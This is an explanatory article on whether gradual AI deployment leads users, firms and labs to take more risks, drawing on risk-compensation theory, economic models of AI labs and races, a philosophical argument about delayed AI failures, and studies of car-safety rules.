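# Does gradual AI deployment lead users and institutions to take more risks?

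## What are incremental deployment and risk compensation?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it feel safer. Most of the debate about whether this happens has concerned cars and roads. The same question arises for artificial intelligence because AI companies keep replacing their systems with versions that make fewer mistakes. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default model with one that invented false statements much less often in the company's internal tests, according to a news item on the German site ifun.de (Nicolas, 2026, *ChatGPT*).

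Suppose a small importer uses ChatGPT to summarise supplier contracts and compares each summary with the original. An update reduces the chatbot's errors per document, and for a few weeks she finds none. She stops comparing, and then starts asking the chatbot to draft contracts, which she signs after a glance. Nobody catches the remaining errors now, and each can cost her more. Whether she is safer than before depends on the size of all these changes, and a test of the chatbot alone measures only the change in its error rate.

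### Releasing AI in steps

Incremental deployment means releasing AI in steps of rising capability, access or autonomy, with use and observation between steps. OpenAI's releases in late summer 2026 included steps of all three kinds. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes how the company launched a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and later the same month extended its advances to cheaper and faster models. A few weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT had become able to finish tasks on some websites that require a login while the user does something else. Some paying users could also set it to respond whenever a new email arrived. Free users got a smaller step, with up to three scheduled tasks that could each run at most once a day.

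In this role ChatGPT is an AI agent, an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending email or making purchases. Some of its actions need the user's approval first. The request for approval is called a permission prompt. It is one kind of safeguard, a technical or procedural measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system.

A release can make each task safer by reducing errors or improving safeguards. People also get used to a system even if the company never updates it, so if they become less cautious after an update, the update may not be the reason.

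A model can also perform better without being safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, warns against confusing gains in performance with gains in safety. A model that gets more facts right is less likely to mislead its user on any given question, but the harm also depends on the people and procedures around the model.

Releases also combine changes that may have opposite effects on how much risk users take. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had students inflate a simulated balloon for money. Each pump earned a little more, and a burst balloon earned nothing. In the first experiment, with 55 students in the analysis, people took less risk when the computer did the pumping and they only decided when to stop. They averaged about 14.8 pumps on balloons that didn't burst, compared with 17.0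 when they pumped by hand. In the later experiments, people again took less risk with a higher level of automation, but they took more risk with a more reliable decision aid. Each balloon was worth only a few cents, so the results may not apply to decisions about contracts. Still, they are a reason to consider greater autonomy and greater reliability separately when asking how people respond to a new release.

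### Risk compensation and its neighbours

In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund described the idea behind risk compensation as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. This can be a reasonable choice. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) sets out the economic version, in which safety is one of several things people value. A driver whose car becomes safer can trade some of the added safety for speed and keep the rest.

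The importer may likewise have good reason to check less. If the new summaries are almost always right, checking every one wastes her time. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is for a given task, so a real improvement justifies somewhat less checking. If she is making a mistake, it may be trusting the system to draft contracts because its summaries have been reliable.

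Risk homeostasis is a stronger theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they accept. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk the population is willing to take. He compares this level to the setting on a house thermostat in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011). A sluggish heating system makes the temperature fluctuate, but only a new setting changes the long-run average. The geographer John Adams also uses a "risk thermostat" in *Risky Business* (1999). In his version, the setting varies from person to person and responds to the rewards of risk-taking, while people's own accidents and those of others affect how dangerous they think the world is.

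Risk compensation does not specify how much of a safety gain riskier behavior will cancel. Risk homeostasis predicts that harm should gradually return to its old level after a safety gain or a new danger, unless something changes the level of risk that people accept. A lasting fall in harm that is smaller than engineers expected would therefore fit compensation and count against homeostasis. This test is hard to apply because, as Vrolix notes, homeostasis theory does not explain how to measure the accepted level of risk, so a defender can reply that the level must have changed.

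Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the cost. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard* quotes Paul Krugman's definition, in which one person decides how much risk to take and another bears the cost if things go badly. Adams (2016), in *Risk and Culture*, treats the term as the insurance industry's name for risk compensation, and compares a householder with contents insurance who is careless about locking up to a driver who speeds because of a seat belt. But the seat belt makes a crash less deadly for the driver, whereas the insurance doesn't prevent a burglary and only shifts the financial loss to the insurer. Similarly, a consultant whose client pays for mistakes may skip checks even when the AI system hasn't changed. The way to detect this is to change who pays for mistakes while keeping the system the same.

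Automation complacency is watching a machine less closely because it usually works, whether or not anything has become safer. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. In *The Mirage of Safety*, Abouzahra (2026) proposes an "AI Guard-Down Effect", in which handing interpretation over to an agent gradually makes a person less vigilant. This also seems to be a form of complacency, since it does not require any gain in safety.

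These findings suggest an experiment to distinguish compensation from complacency, in which researchers tell a random half of users about a safety update. If users are compensating, the informed half should change their behaviour soon after the news, because compensation depends on what people believe about safety. Complacency should instead build up during uneventful use, even without news, and should ease when people have fewer other things to attend to.

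An observer will not always be able to tell a decision to check less from wandering attention. Even after an unannounced improvement, users may notice the lack of errors and conclude that the system is safer. The choice of task is clearer evidence of a decision, because a lapse of attention does not explain why the importer decided to move from summaries to contracts.

When people lose skills, they can no longer check an AI's work well even if they try. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a project manager who delegates technical design to an agent and judges its proposals on time and budget, but lacks the engineering background to see a security flaw. The organisation has lost a skill that the manager never had. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) collects workplace risk scenarios, of which 1,782 (21.3%) concern the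 erosion of people's capabilities. In 97% of those, AI assists a worker rather than replacing one. These counts don't measure how often skill loss occurs, but they suggest that keeping a human in the work does not protect against it.

Researchers can test for lost skill by planting errors in a batch of documents and giving people the time and a reason to look hard. People who had merely stopped looking should find about as many errors as they did before they adopted the AI, while those who have lost the skill will find fewer.

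Developers, like users, can respond to safety gains by taking more risks. In *notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) describes a hypothetical AI company that feels able to release a more capable model because a training method has made its models more reliable. He distinguishes this from "crowding out", where a company does less safety work of its own because outsiders are doing more.

### Measuring the offset

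The offset is the share of an expected safety gain that changed behaviour cancels:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected if behaviour had not changed)

Suppose harm stood at 100, engineers expected a safety measure to reduce it to 60, and it fell only to 80. Harm fell by 20 instead of the expected 40, so the offset is 1 − 20/40, or 50%. An offset of 100% means harm did not fall at all, and anything higher means it rose. The offset can also be negative, if the measure prompts people to take more care and harm falls further than expected.

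Traffic researchers have an equivalent formula. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) writes the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the expected change, where f measures how road users respond. The offset is −f, so f is −0.5 in the example above. Evans expects f to be very close to zero for a measure that most users do not know about, such as reinforcing beams inside car doors.

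Evans also objects to the term "risk compensation" because it names an effect after one possible explanation for it. The objection is fair and applies to AI, where an offset of 50% could come entirely from complacency. The formula gives only the size of the loss, so finding the cause requires the kinds of test described above.

The expected reduction in harm is the hardest term in the formula to measure, because nobody observes what would have happened if behaviour had stayed the same. Road engineers estimate it from evidence such as crash tests. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a comparison of the old and new versions' error rates on the same tasks under the same supervision. Some releases add capability without any expected reduction in harm. For those, the offset is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so we can only compare harm before and after the release.

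Quite small changes in human behaviour can produce a large offset. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) contains a simple model in which a person and an AI both look for the same hazard, and harm gets through only if both miss it. If the person catches 80% of hazards and the AI 60%, then 20% × 40%, or 8%, get through. Improve the AI to 70% and the figure falls to 6%. Now let the person relax a little. At a human catch rate of about 73%, some 8% get through again and the offset is 100%. At 70% the figure is 9%, which makes the offset 150%. Ten points of human attention outweigh ten points of AI accuracy here because the person's misses have gone up by half while the AI's have gone down by only a quarter. (The arithmetic assumes that the two miss hazards independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, more harm gets through.)

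Discussions of risk compensation often conflate three claims: that behaviour changes, that the change cancels part of the safety gain, and that the change leaves people worse off than before. Each claim needs different evidence. Records of users checking less show only that behaviour has changed, since some of that change may be calibrated trust. Showing that the change cancels part of the gain requires data on harm and a credible estimate of the expected reduction. Showing that people are worse off requires an offset above 100%. In the worked example, half the gain is lost, but harm is still 20 points lower than before.

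"Worse off" here refers only to harm. If the importer now handles twice as many contracts at her old level of risk, the offset is 100%, but she may be very happy with the result.

*AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a climber whose safety aid backfires. Chalk improves her grip, so she gets higher before she falls, and the fall is worse. The paper compares this to a safety measure that delays an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful. Such a measure backfires only if the failure would happen anyway and does more damage when it happens later, and the paper assumes both. The example also shows why the formula refers to harm rather than the number of falls, since the climber falls once with or without chalk.

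### Harm per use, total harm and harm to others

Exposure is how much a system is used, for what tasks and with what access. Harm depends on both exposure and the failure rate. Estimates of the offset can differ widely for the same events, depending on what one counts.

A thought experiment in Wilde's entry in the ILO Encyclopaedia shows how the offset depends on what is measured. A new cigarette causes half as many deaths per cigarette, and smokers respond by smoking twice as many. Deaths per cigarette have fallen as expected, so the offset by that measure is zero, but deaths per smoker haven't changed, so the offset by that measure is 100%. Wilde adds that fewer people would quit and more would start, so smoking deaths in the whole population would rise, which puts the offset above 100%. He then supposes that people would cut back on other unhealthy habits, leaving total deaths from lifestyle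 about the same and returning the offset to 100%. That last step relies on his theory, while the earlier ones require only the assumption that people smoke more when smoking is less dangerous.

The error rate per task is the easiest number for AI developers to measure, but it can fall while total errors rise. If a new version halves the rate and people use the system for three times as many tasks of the same kind, total errors go up by half.

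It also matters who suffers the harm. Vrolix reports that the economist Sam Peltzman, in a 1975 study of American car-safety rules, found a shift of deaths from drivers to pedestrians. The offset can therefore be small for the people a safety measure protects and well over 100% for those around them, a difference that a single figure for everyone would hide. The bystanders do not get the time saved either. Adams notes that a truck driver can do a cyclist far more harm than the cyclist can do in return. He compares the truck driver to the people who decide how safe consumer goods and workplaces will be, who seldom suffer the consequences themselves. An importer who signs a bad contract bears at least some of the loss from her own mistake, but a company that uses AI to screen job applicants may bear very little of the harm that screening errors do to the applicants.

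## When would safety gains be partly or wholly cancelled in theory?

Economists explain risk compensation by counting the harm people can expect from a risky activity as part of its price, along with time and money. A safety measure lowers that price by reducing the expected harm, and people usually do more of something when its price falls. For example, better brakes reduce the expected harm from driving fast, and fewer errors in AI summaries reduce the expected harm from not checking them.

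The direction of the effect isn't very controversial, at least for large changes. In *notes on risk compensation*, Trammell repeats a well-known thought experiment in which a government bans seat belts and fits every steering wheel with metal spikes pointing at the driver's chest. People would obviously drive more carefully. The size of the effect is harder to predict because, as with Wilde's safer cigarette, total harm can't be inferred from a reduction in harm per use.

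### A lab decides how far to go

Trammell's model shows, in one simple case, what determines how much of a safety gain is cancelled. An AI lab chooses a number C, which stands for how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys the AI, or both. S is the amount of safety work, which people outside the lab have done before the lab chooses C. The AI then either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe.

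The lab can offset added safety work only if it can respond to that work. If it had to set C before outsiders added safety work, more safety work would always improve the chance of survival.

Trammell assumes this chance of survival:

survival = e^(−C/S)

It equals 1 when C is 0, falls as C rises, and is higher for a larger S. If everyone survives, the lab's payoff is C + k. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the lab, so an extra unit of C adds one unit of payoff by definition. Catastrophe has a payoff of 0, which makes k the value the lab puts on life without the AI. The lab therefore maximises

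expected payoff = (C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Suppose the lab considers raising C slightly. Per unit of C, its payoff after survival grows by a fraction 1/(C + k), while the chance of survival shrinks by a fraction 1/S. Going further is worth the risk as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the lab stops where C + k = S. (Differentiating the expected payoff gives e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which is zero at the same point.) The solution is

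C = S − k

when S is greater than k. When it isn't, even the first bit of capability costs more than it brings, and the lab chooses C = 0. Putting the solution back into the survival formula gives e^(−1 + k/S).

Now let k be 1. At S = 1, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. At S = 2, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3, and the chance is 0.47. The chance of survival keeps falling as safety work increases, approaching about 0.37.

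The reason is that capability grows faster than safety. When S doubles from 2 to 4, the fractional loss from extra capability halves. The lab then raises capability until the fractional gain has also halved, which requires C + 1 to double from 2 to 4. C itself therefore triples, from 1 to 3.

If the lab had kept C at 1, moving from S = 2 to S = 4 would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Because the lab raises C, the chance rises to 53% instead, an offset of about 178%. The offset is undefined for the step from S = 1 to S = 2, because the lab deploys nothing at S = 1 and so there is no risk for the safety work to reduce.

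The result depends heavily on k. With k = 0, the lab considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. It then chooses C = S, and the chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, so the offset is exactly 100%. This looks just like Wilde's risk homeostasis, although the lab has no target level of risk and is only weighing harms against benefits. Safety work raises the chance of survival when k is negative and lowers it when k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case.

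He also describes the same choice as a shopping problem, in which the lab wants both capability and survival but must give up some of one to get more of the other. Doubling S lets the lab have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so safety work acts as a discount on capability. Just as a shopper who gets a discount on one good may or may not spend some of the savings on another, the lab may or may not use some of the safety gain to improve its chance of survival.

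Something similar has happened with real technologies such as planes. They became safe enough for mass use, and the increase in flying led to more crashes overall. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer plane crashes than there are now.

### Why a ceiling limits compensation

Once many people were flying, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Trammell attributes this to how little there was left to gain from recklessness, since even the most careless flying would only make tickets slightly cheaper and let passengers skip the safety video.

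In the basic model, C has no upper limit, so there is always more to gain. A real lab would stop somewhere even without fear of catastrophe, because capability costs money to build and run. Trammell models this by capping C. The table compares the lab's choices at k = 1 without a cap and with a cap of 1.

| Safety work S | C without a cap | Survival | C with a cap of 1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
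| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.90 |

With the cap, survival falls until S = 2 and then rises. Up to S = 2, the lab uses every gain in safety to increase capability. After that, it has all the capability it can use, so any further gain in safety goes entirely to survival.

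The sudden switch at S = 2 is an artefact of a hard cap, and Trammell calls it suspicious. He expects that in reality concern for safety always restrains people at least a little. For example, making planes 1% safer might make pilots very slightly more careless, though by less than 1%.

How much of a safety gain is cancelled therefore depends on how far current use falls short of what people would do if they had no safety worries. Trammell's example of a large shortfall is heroin, which he assumes is more enjoyable than alcohol and avoided mainly because it is so dangerous. If heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now. It would then kill more people than alcohol does now, which is already more than heroin kills today. He expects the same logic to explain why racing drivers seem to compensate more than ordinary drivers, since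 a little extra speed can win a race but is worth much less on the way to work.

Trammell also tries a different survival formula, 1 − C²/S with k = 0, and again gets a constant chance of survival, this time 2/3. The formula S/(C + S) doesn't quite give the same results, although he lists it as doing so. Under it, once S exceeds k, the lab always prefers more capability, so without a cap it never settles on a choice and the chance of survival falls towards zero.

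How much of a safety gain is cancelled depends on whether safety work does more for very capable systems than for modest ones. In all these formulas, the lab can increase capability further and keep the same odds. Safety work that protected only modest systems would give the lab a reason to keep its systems modest. Ideally, according to Trammell, safety work would make it much safer to deploy a system the lab was going to deploy anyway, without doing the same for a more powerful one it was holding back out of fear.

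### Misjudged risk and delay

Risk compensation doesn't require a mistake, although people often describe it as users overestimating how well a safety measure works. The lab in Trammell's model makes no mistakes and still compensates. Misjudgement can make things worse, depending on the kind.

Suppose a lab always believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, so it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and no cap, survival falls from 0.37 at S = 1 to 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.17 at S = 4. The lab is in much more danger than before at every level of S, but more safety work still lowers survival.

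A lab compensates more when it overestimates what *additional* safety work achieves. Suppose the amount of safety work is S, but the lab acts as if it were S². At S = 1 it makes no error and deploys nothing. At S = 2 it chooses C = 3, and at S = 4 it chooses C = 15, which leaves a 2% chance of survival. A lab that underestimates the value of additional safety work compensates less than a well-informed one. Trammell therefore suggests, all else equal, favouring safety improvements whose effectiveness people underestimate. By the same logic, Evans expects that drivers won't respond to hidden beams in car doors. This approach is limited for AI because a lab usually can't adopt a safety technique without knowing about it.

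A commenter on Trammell's post objects that AI labs and safety researchers may want much the same things and disagree mainly about how large the risk is. Trammell accepts that they may differ more about the risk than about what they want, but replies that this wouldn't change how compensation works, provided that their risk estimates differ only by a constant proportion.

Until people respond to a safety measure, the risk is lower than before. Trammell suggests that drivers may take years to respond, because they have to notice that fewer of their friends are getting hurt and then change their habits. Speed limits may take even longer to change. This delay makes the offset harder to measure, because a study that ends early could report an offset near zero for a measure whose benefits later disappear. Measurement is also harder with AI because a company may release the next version before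 people have finished responding to the last one.

### Competition

The lab in Trammell's model has no competitors. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore what happens when several companies compete. It uses a model that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out in an August 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*.

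Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, introduces the model by asking why a safety discovery might not make deployed AI systems any safer. In its hypothetical example, researchers discover how to make many AI systems act according to human values with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as they were before the discovery.

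The model uses a curve showing the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. A safety discovery moves the curve, so that a system with the same performance is now safer. But a company can instead use the discovery to raise performance, giving up some or all of the added safety. Its rivals can do the same, and a company that keeps the extra safety may lose to one that doesn't. In the model, this competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

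Safety gains stop being cancelled at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Like Trammell's cap, the boundary keeps a company that has reached it from turning extra safety into performance, so safety improvements reduce risk.

A small safety discovery may therefore only bring companies closer to the boundary, in which case they offset all of the gain by taking more risk, while a large one takes them to the boundary with some of the gain left. The capped version of Trammell's model shows the same pattern even without competition. If S rises from 1.5 to 2, survival drops from 0.72 to 0.61. Survival returns to 0.72 when S reaches 3, and only improvements beyond that are a net gain.

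The two models differ on how often safety work makes things worse. Trammell expects this whenever life without the AI is better than the catastrophe and capability is far below its cap, though he thinks compensation is usually only partial in practice. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely. In its model, that would require both a particular rule for who wins the competition and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's survival formula assumes that kind of improvement, which is a reason to be careful with his more dramatic numbers. However, Modeling Cooperation's model leaves out the possibility that safety discoveries might also help researchers push the performance boundary outwards, which the group says would bring back some compensation.

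Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). They find that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making the riskiest technologies safer if competitors aren't already deploying them. The condition makes sense because a state that already uses the riskiest version can't switch to a riskier one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In such a race, competitors have a stronger incentive to convert safety gains into performance.

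Companies also decide how much to spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, if a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

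Competition can lower k, because a lab that decides not to deploy may see a rival win, whereas a lone lab would keep the world as it was. In Trammell's formula, a lower k makes the lab go further at any given S, but it also makes additional safety work backfire less. Competition could therefore raise risk a lot while making the response to safety gains look milder.

### The doomed rock climber

A more general argument against some safety work is the one about the climber and the chalk, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne. Their paper, *AI Safety*, sets out the version for AI in four premises:

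1. *Certain failure.* An AI system will have a safety failure, which the authors define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* If we provide the safety measure, we should expect the AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. *Common decency.* We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

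The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't provide the safety measure. Its premises about power and damage concern only what we should expect, so they can hold even if some powerful systems do little damage when they fail and some weaker ones do a lot. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists for aircraft maintenance, since a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

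Unlike Trammell's model, this argument doesn't depend on anyone responding to the safety measure, so proof that developers never compensate wouldn't refute it. It requires only that AI keeps getting more powerful while the measure merely delays the first failure. The paper also mentions that behaviour could contribute, since AI that seems safe may attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner.

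Most people will want to deny that failure is certain. The paper calls this reply optimism and points out that it requires more than a belief that safety work will prevent many disasters. If disasters are less frequent, AI will be more powerful by the time the next one happens. Optimists therefore need safety to improve faster than the danger grows.

The paper gives reasons to doubt that safety can keep up with increasingly powerful AI. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as the programmers who write the safeguards and the switches that cut the power. Each further step towards perfect reliability is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. The paper also considers using powerful AI to protect us from powerful AI, but a disaster could happen if that protection fell behind even briefly.

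Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of harm and a failure later would do 100. If the later failure is certain, delaying failure makes the harm ten times greater. If the safety measure might prevent failure altogether, it is worth having as long as the chance of the later failure is below 10%. That condition is hard to meet, so delay can still do more harm than good even when the later failure is uncertain. The result depends on how quickly the damage grows compared with how quickly safety improves, and the paper gives no figures for either.

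Another reply is to make failures less harmful, like putting a net under the climber. The paper does not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI might spread. But it argues that such measures would probably do little against a final catastrophe, since some damage is irreversible, and that they might make failure more likely to come either very early or very late. If harm grows with the square of the number of years, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, but an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. The paper concedes that handles fixed to the rock would be different, because they make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. A higher climb might then be less dangerous overall.

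Holism, as the paper calls it, is the reply that we shouldn't judge a safety measure by the first failure alone. One version says that we may learn more from a worse failure. The paper answers that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb, and that people and institutions learn slowly anyway. Another version says the benefits of AI may outweigh even a final catastrophe, a view the paper treats as a dangerous gamble.

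In the most interesting version, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Doing so makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but saving the village is still clearly right. The paper treats holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but this example seems to challenge the getting-worse premise instead, because saving the village makes the first failure bigger while making the world better.

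They reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen. For example, losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument, in which more protection only makes the next failure worse. They admit that cases like this are complicated, and it's not clear why AI would be simpler.

Published replies to *AI Safety* are scarce. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, and the University of Hong Kong's record for it lists no citations in the Scopus database. Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* answers a related argument by Inchul Yum, who worries that AI which is easier to align with human values is also easier for malicious people to control. Yum's argument concerns who controls the AI, not when it fails, so a reply to it doesn't address the climber argument.

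On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a frequent topic, one reader of the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues asked whether it assumes its conclusion. That criticism is too hasty, since each premise is a substantive claim that someone might deny, but the claim that failure is certain does rest on strong assumptions. Another reader objected that the paper overlooks pausing or halting AI development, the main safety measure that some people argue for. A pause would escape the argument, because it would stop AI from becoming more powerful. But this is a weak objection to the paper, which lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from its view.

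### If developers aren't holding back

A third reader on LessWrong remarked that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to align AI. If so, this undermines the case for compensation, at least among developers, because someone already going as fast as possible can't respond to a safety gain by going faster.

A commenter on *notes on risk compensation* mainly objects to applying the model to AI because strong compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people hold back a lot from what they would do if they had no safety worries. The commenter sees no such restraint in the world and thinks there may never be any, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell, who wrote the post in 2024, largely agreed about the situation at the time. He expected it to change if AI came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks, since developers would then have a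 strong reason to hold back and a lot to gain from any safety work that let them stop holding back.

The objection implies that safety work does the most good where developers care least about safety. Suppose S is 1.5 in the capped model, with k = 1. A careful lab chooses C = 0.5 and has a 72% chance of survival, while a reckless lab ignores the risk, goes to the cap of 1 and has a 51% chance. If S rises to 2, the reckless lab's chance rises to 61%, but the careful lab's falls to 61% because it responds by raising C to 1. Modeling Cooperation reaches a similar conclusion, that safety improvements may be most useful when companies aren't safety-conscious. The reckless lab still never does better than the careful one, so the result doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

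A theoretical model can't establish whether developers hold back for safety reasons, and this may differ between companies and over time. The objection seems weaker for users. The importer who compares every AI summary with the original contract is holding back, and so is a company that doesn't let an AI agent access its bank account. Both could relax these precautions considerably when the AI improves.

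The commenter adds that a lot of safety work both lowers the risk and gives people a shared picture of how large it is. This matters when many actors could each go ahead, because the one who goes first is likely to be whoever underestimates the danger most. Narrowing disagreement about the danger restrains that actor in particular. Trammell similarly suggests that people worried about risk compensation could use model evaluations to tell decision-makers about risks they are underestimating, or support a policy that limits capability directly.

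### When compensation leaves people better off

In Trammell's model, the lab prefers to have the extra safety work even when the chance of survival falls. With k = 1 and no cap, its expected payoff is 1 at S = 1, 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4. The lab could have kept C unchanged and taken the whole gain as safety, so if it judged the risks correctly and chose something else, it must prefer the result. The same is true of the importer who handles twice as many contracts at her old level of risk, if she judges the risk correctly and bears any losses herself.

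Safety work that helps the lab can still leave other people worse off if they share the risk but receive little of the benefit. Imagine a bystander who values life without the AI at 1, as the lab does, but receives only a tenth of what the lab gets from each unit of C. As S rises from 1 to 2 to 4, her expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0.61, while the lab's rises. If C is capped at 1, her payoff eventually rises too, but S has to exceed about 10 before she is better off than with no AI.

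Misjudging S can also turn the lab's own gain into a loss. When S is 2, a lab that believes S is 4 chooses C = 3. It expects a payoff of 1.89 but gets 0.89, less than the 1 it would have had by deploying nothing.

Companies in a race can end up worse off even when each judges the risks correctly. If two rivals both convert a safety gain into speed, neither gets ahead, and both face more danger than if they had kept the gain. Yet each would do worse by keeping the gain while its rival sped up. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. That may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation of their own industry while spending billions on the race.

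## What do studies of cars, sport and medicine show?

Researchers have argued about Peltzman's 1975 study of the first American car-safety rules since it appeared. From the mid-1960s, the rules required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens and dual braking systems. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman concluded that it had saved no lives overall, an offset of about 100%.

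### Peltzman and his critics

To judge the rules, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without them. He used American data from 1947 to 1972. As Vrolix explains, Peltzman related the death rate before the rules to alcohol, the number of young drivers, speed, the cost of accidents, income and a trend over time, and then projected it forward. The actual death rate was about the same as the projection. He reached the same conclusion when he compared places instead of years.

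Peltzman's detailed results seemed to fit risk compensation. Fewer car occupants died than he had projected, but more pedestrians did, and more accidents damaged only property. Drivers who felt protected and drove faster would produce this pattern, since padded dashboards don't protect pedestrians. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes Peltzman as saying he could "most confidently" put forward the finding that the rules had not affected the death rate. He was more cautious about the reason, claiming in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) only that the evidence broadly fitted some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

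*Business Week* covered the work at length in June 1975, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), and detailed criticism soon followed. Joksch and Peltzman's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) contains H. C. Joksch's objections and Peltzman's reply. Joksch thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Some of the variables were also correlated. If income and the time trend rise together, for example, it is hard to tell from a regression which of them matters, and a projection beyond the original data can go badly wrong. Joksch rebuilt the equations for the national data and found them so unstable that he considered them useless for prediction. This was a serious problem because Peltzman's whole result was a comparison with a prediction.

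Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman had grouped deaths, since a rise in motorcycling would increase deaths outside cars even if car drivers behaved no differently. When Robertson accounted for the different types of vehicle and dropped the proxy measures he considered misleading, the results suggested that the rules had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians.

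The dispute went on into the 1980s. Graham and Garber (1984) wrote in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that many researchers believed the standards had failed to save lives. In the same year, Crandall and Graham published new estimates that used data up to 1981 and included factors Peltzman had left out, such as the weight of cars and the shares of driving on rural roads and motorways. According to Vrolix, they found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

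The American road death rate fell by about 3% a year on average from 1920 to 2010, according to *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026). It was falling for decades before the safety rules and would probably have kept falling without them, so the long-run trend can't show what effect the rules had.

In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says that if an undergraduate handed it in today, he would ask them to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the theory that people respond to safety measures, and that the remaining debate is about how much they respond in each case.

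### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws allow a better test because different places passed them at different times and the expected gain is large. Vrolix cites estimates that wearing a belt reduces a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in an accident by 40–50%.

Britain made seat belts compulsory for drivers on 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin (1986) modelled monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984 and found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23% after the law, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They left open whether risk compensation or something else caused the rise.

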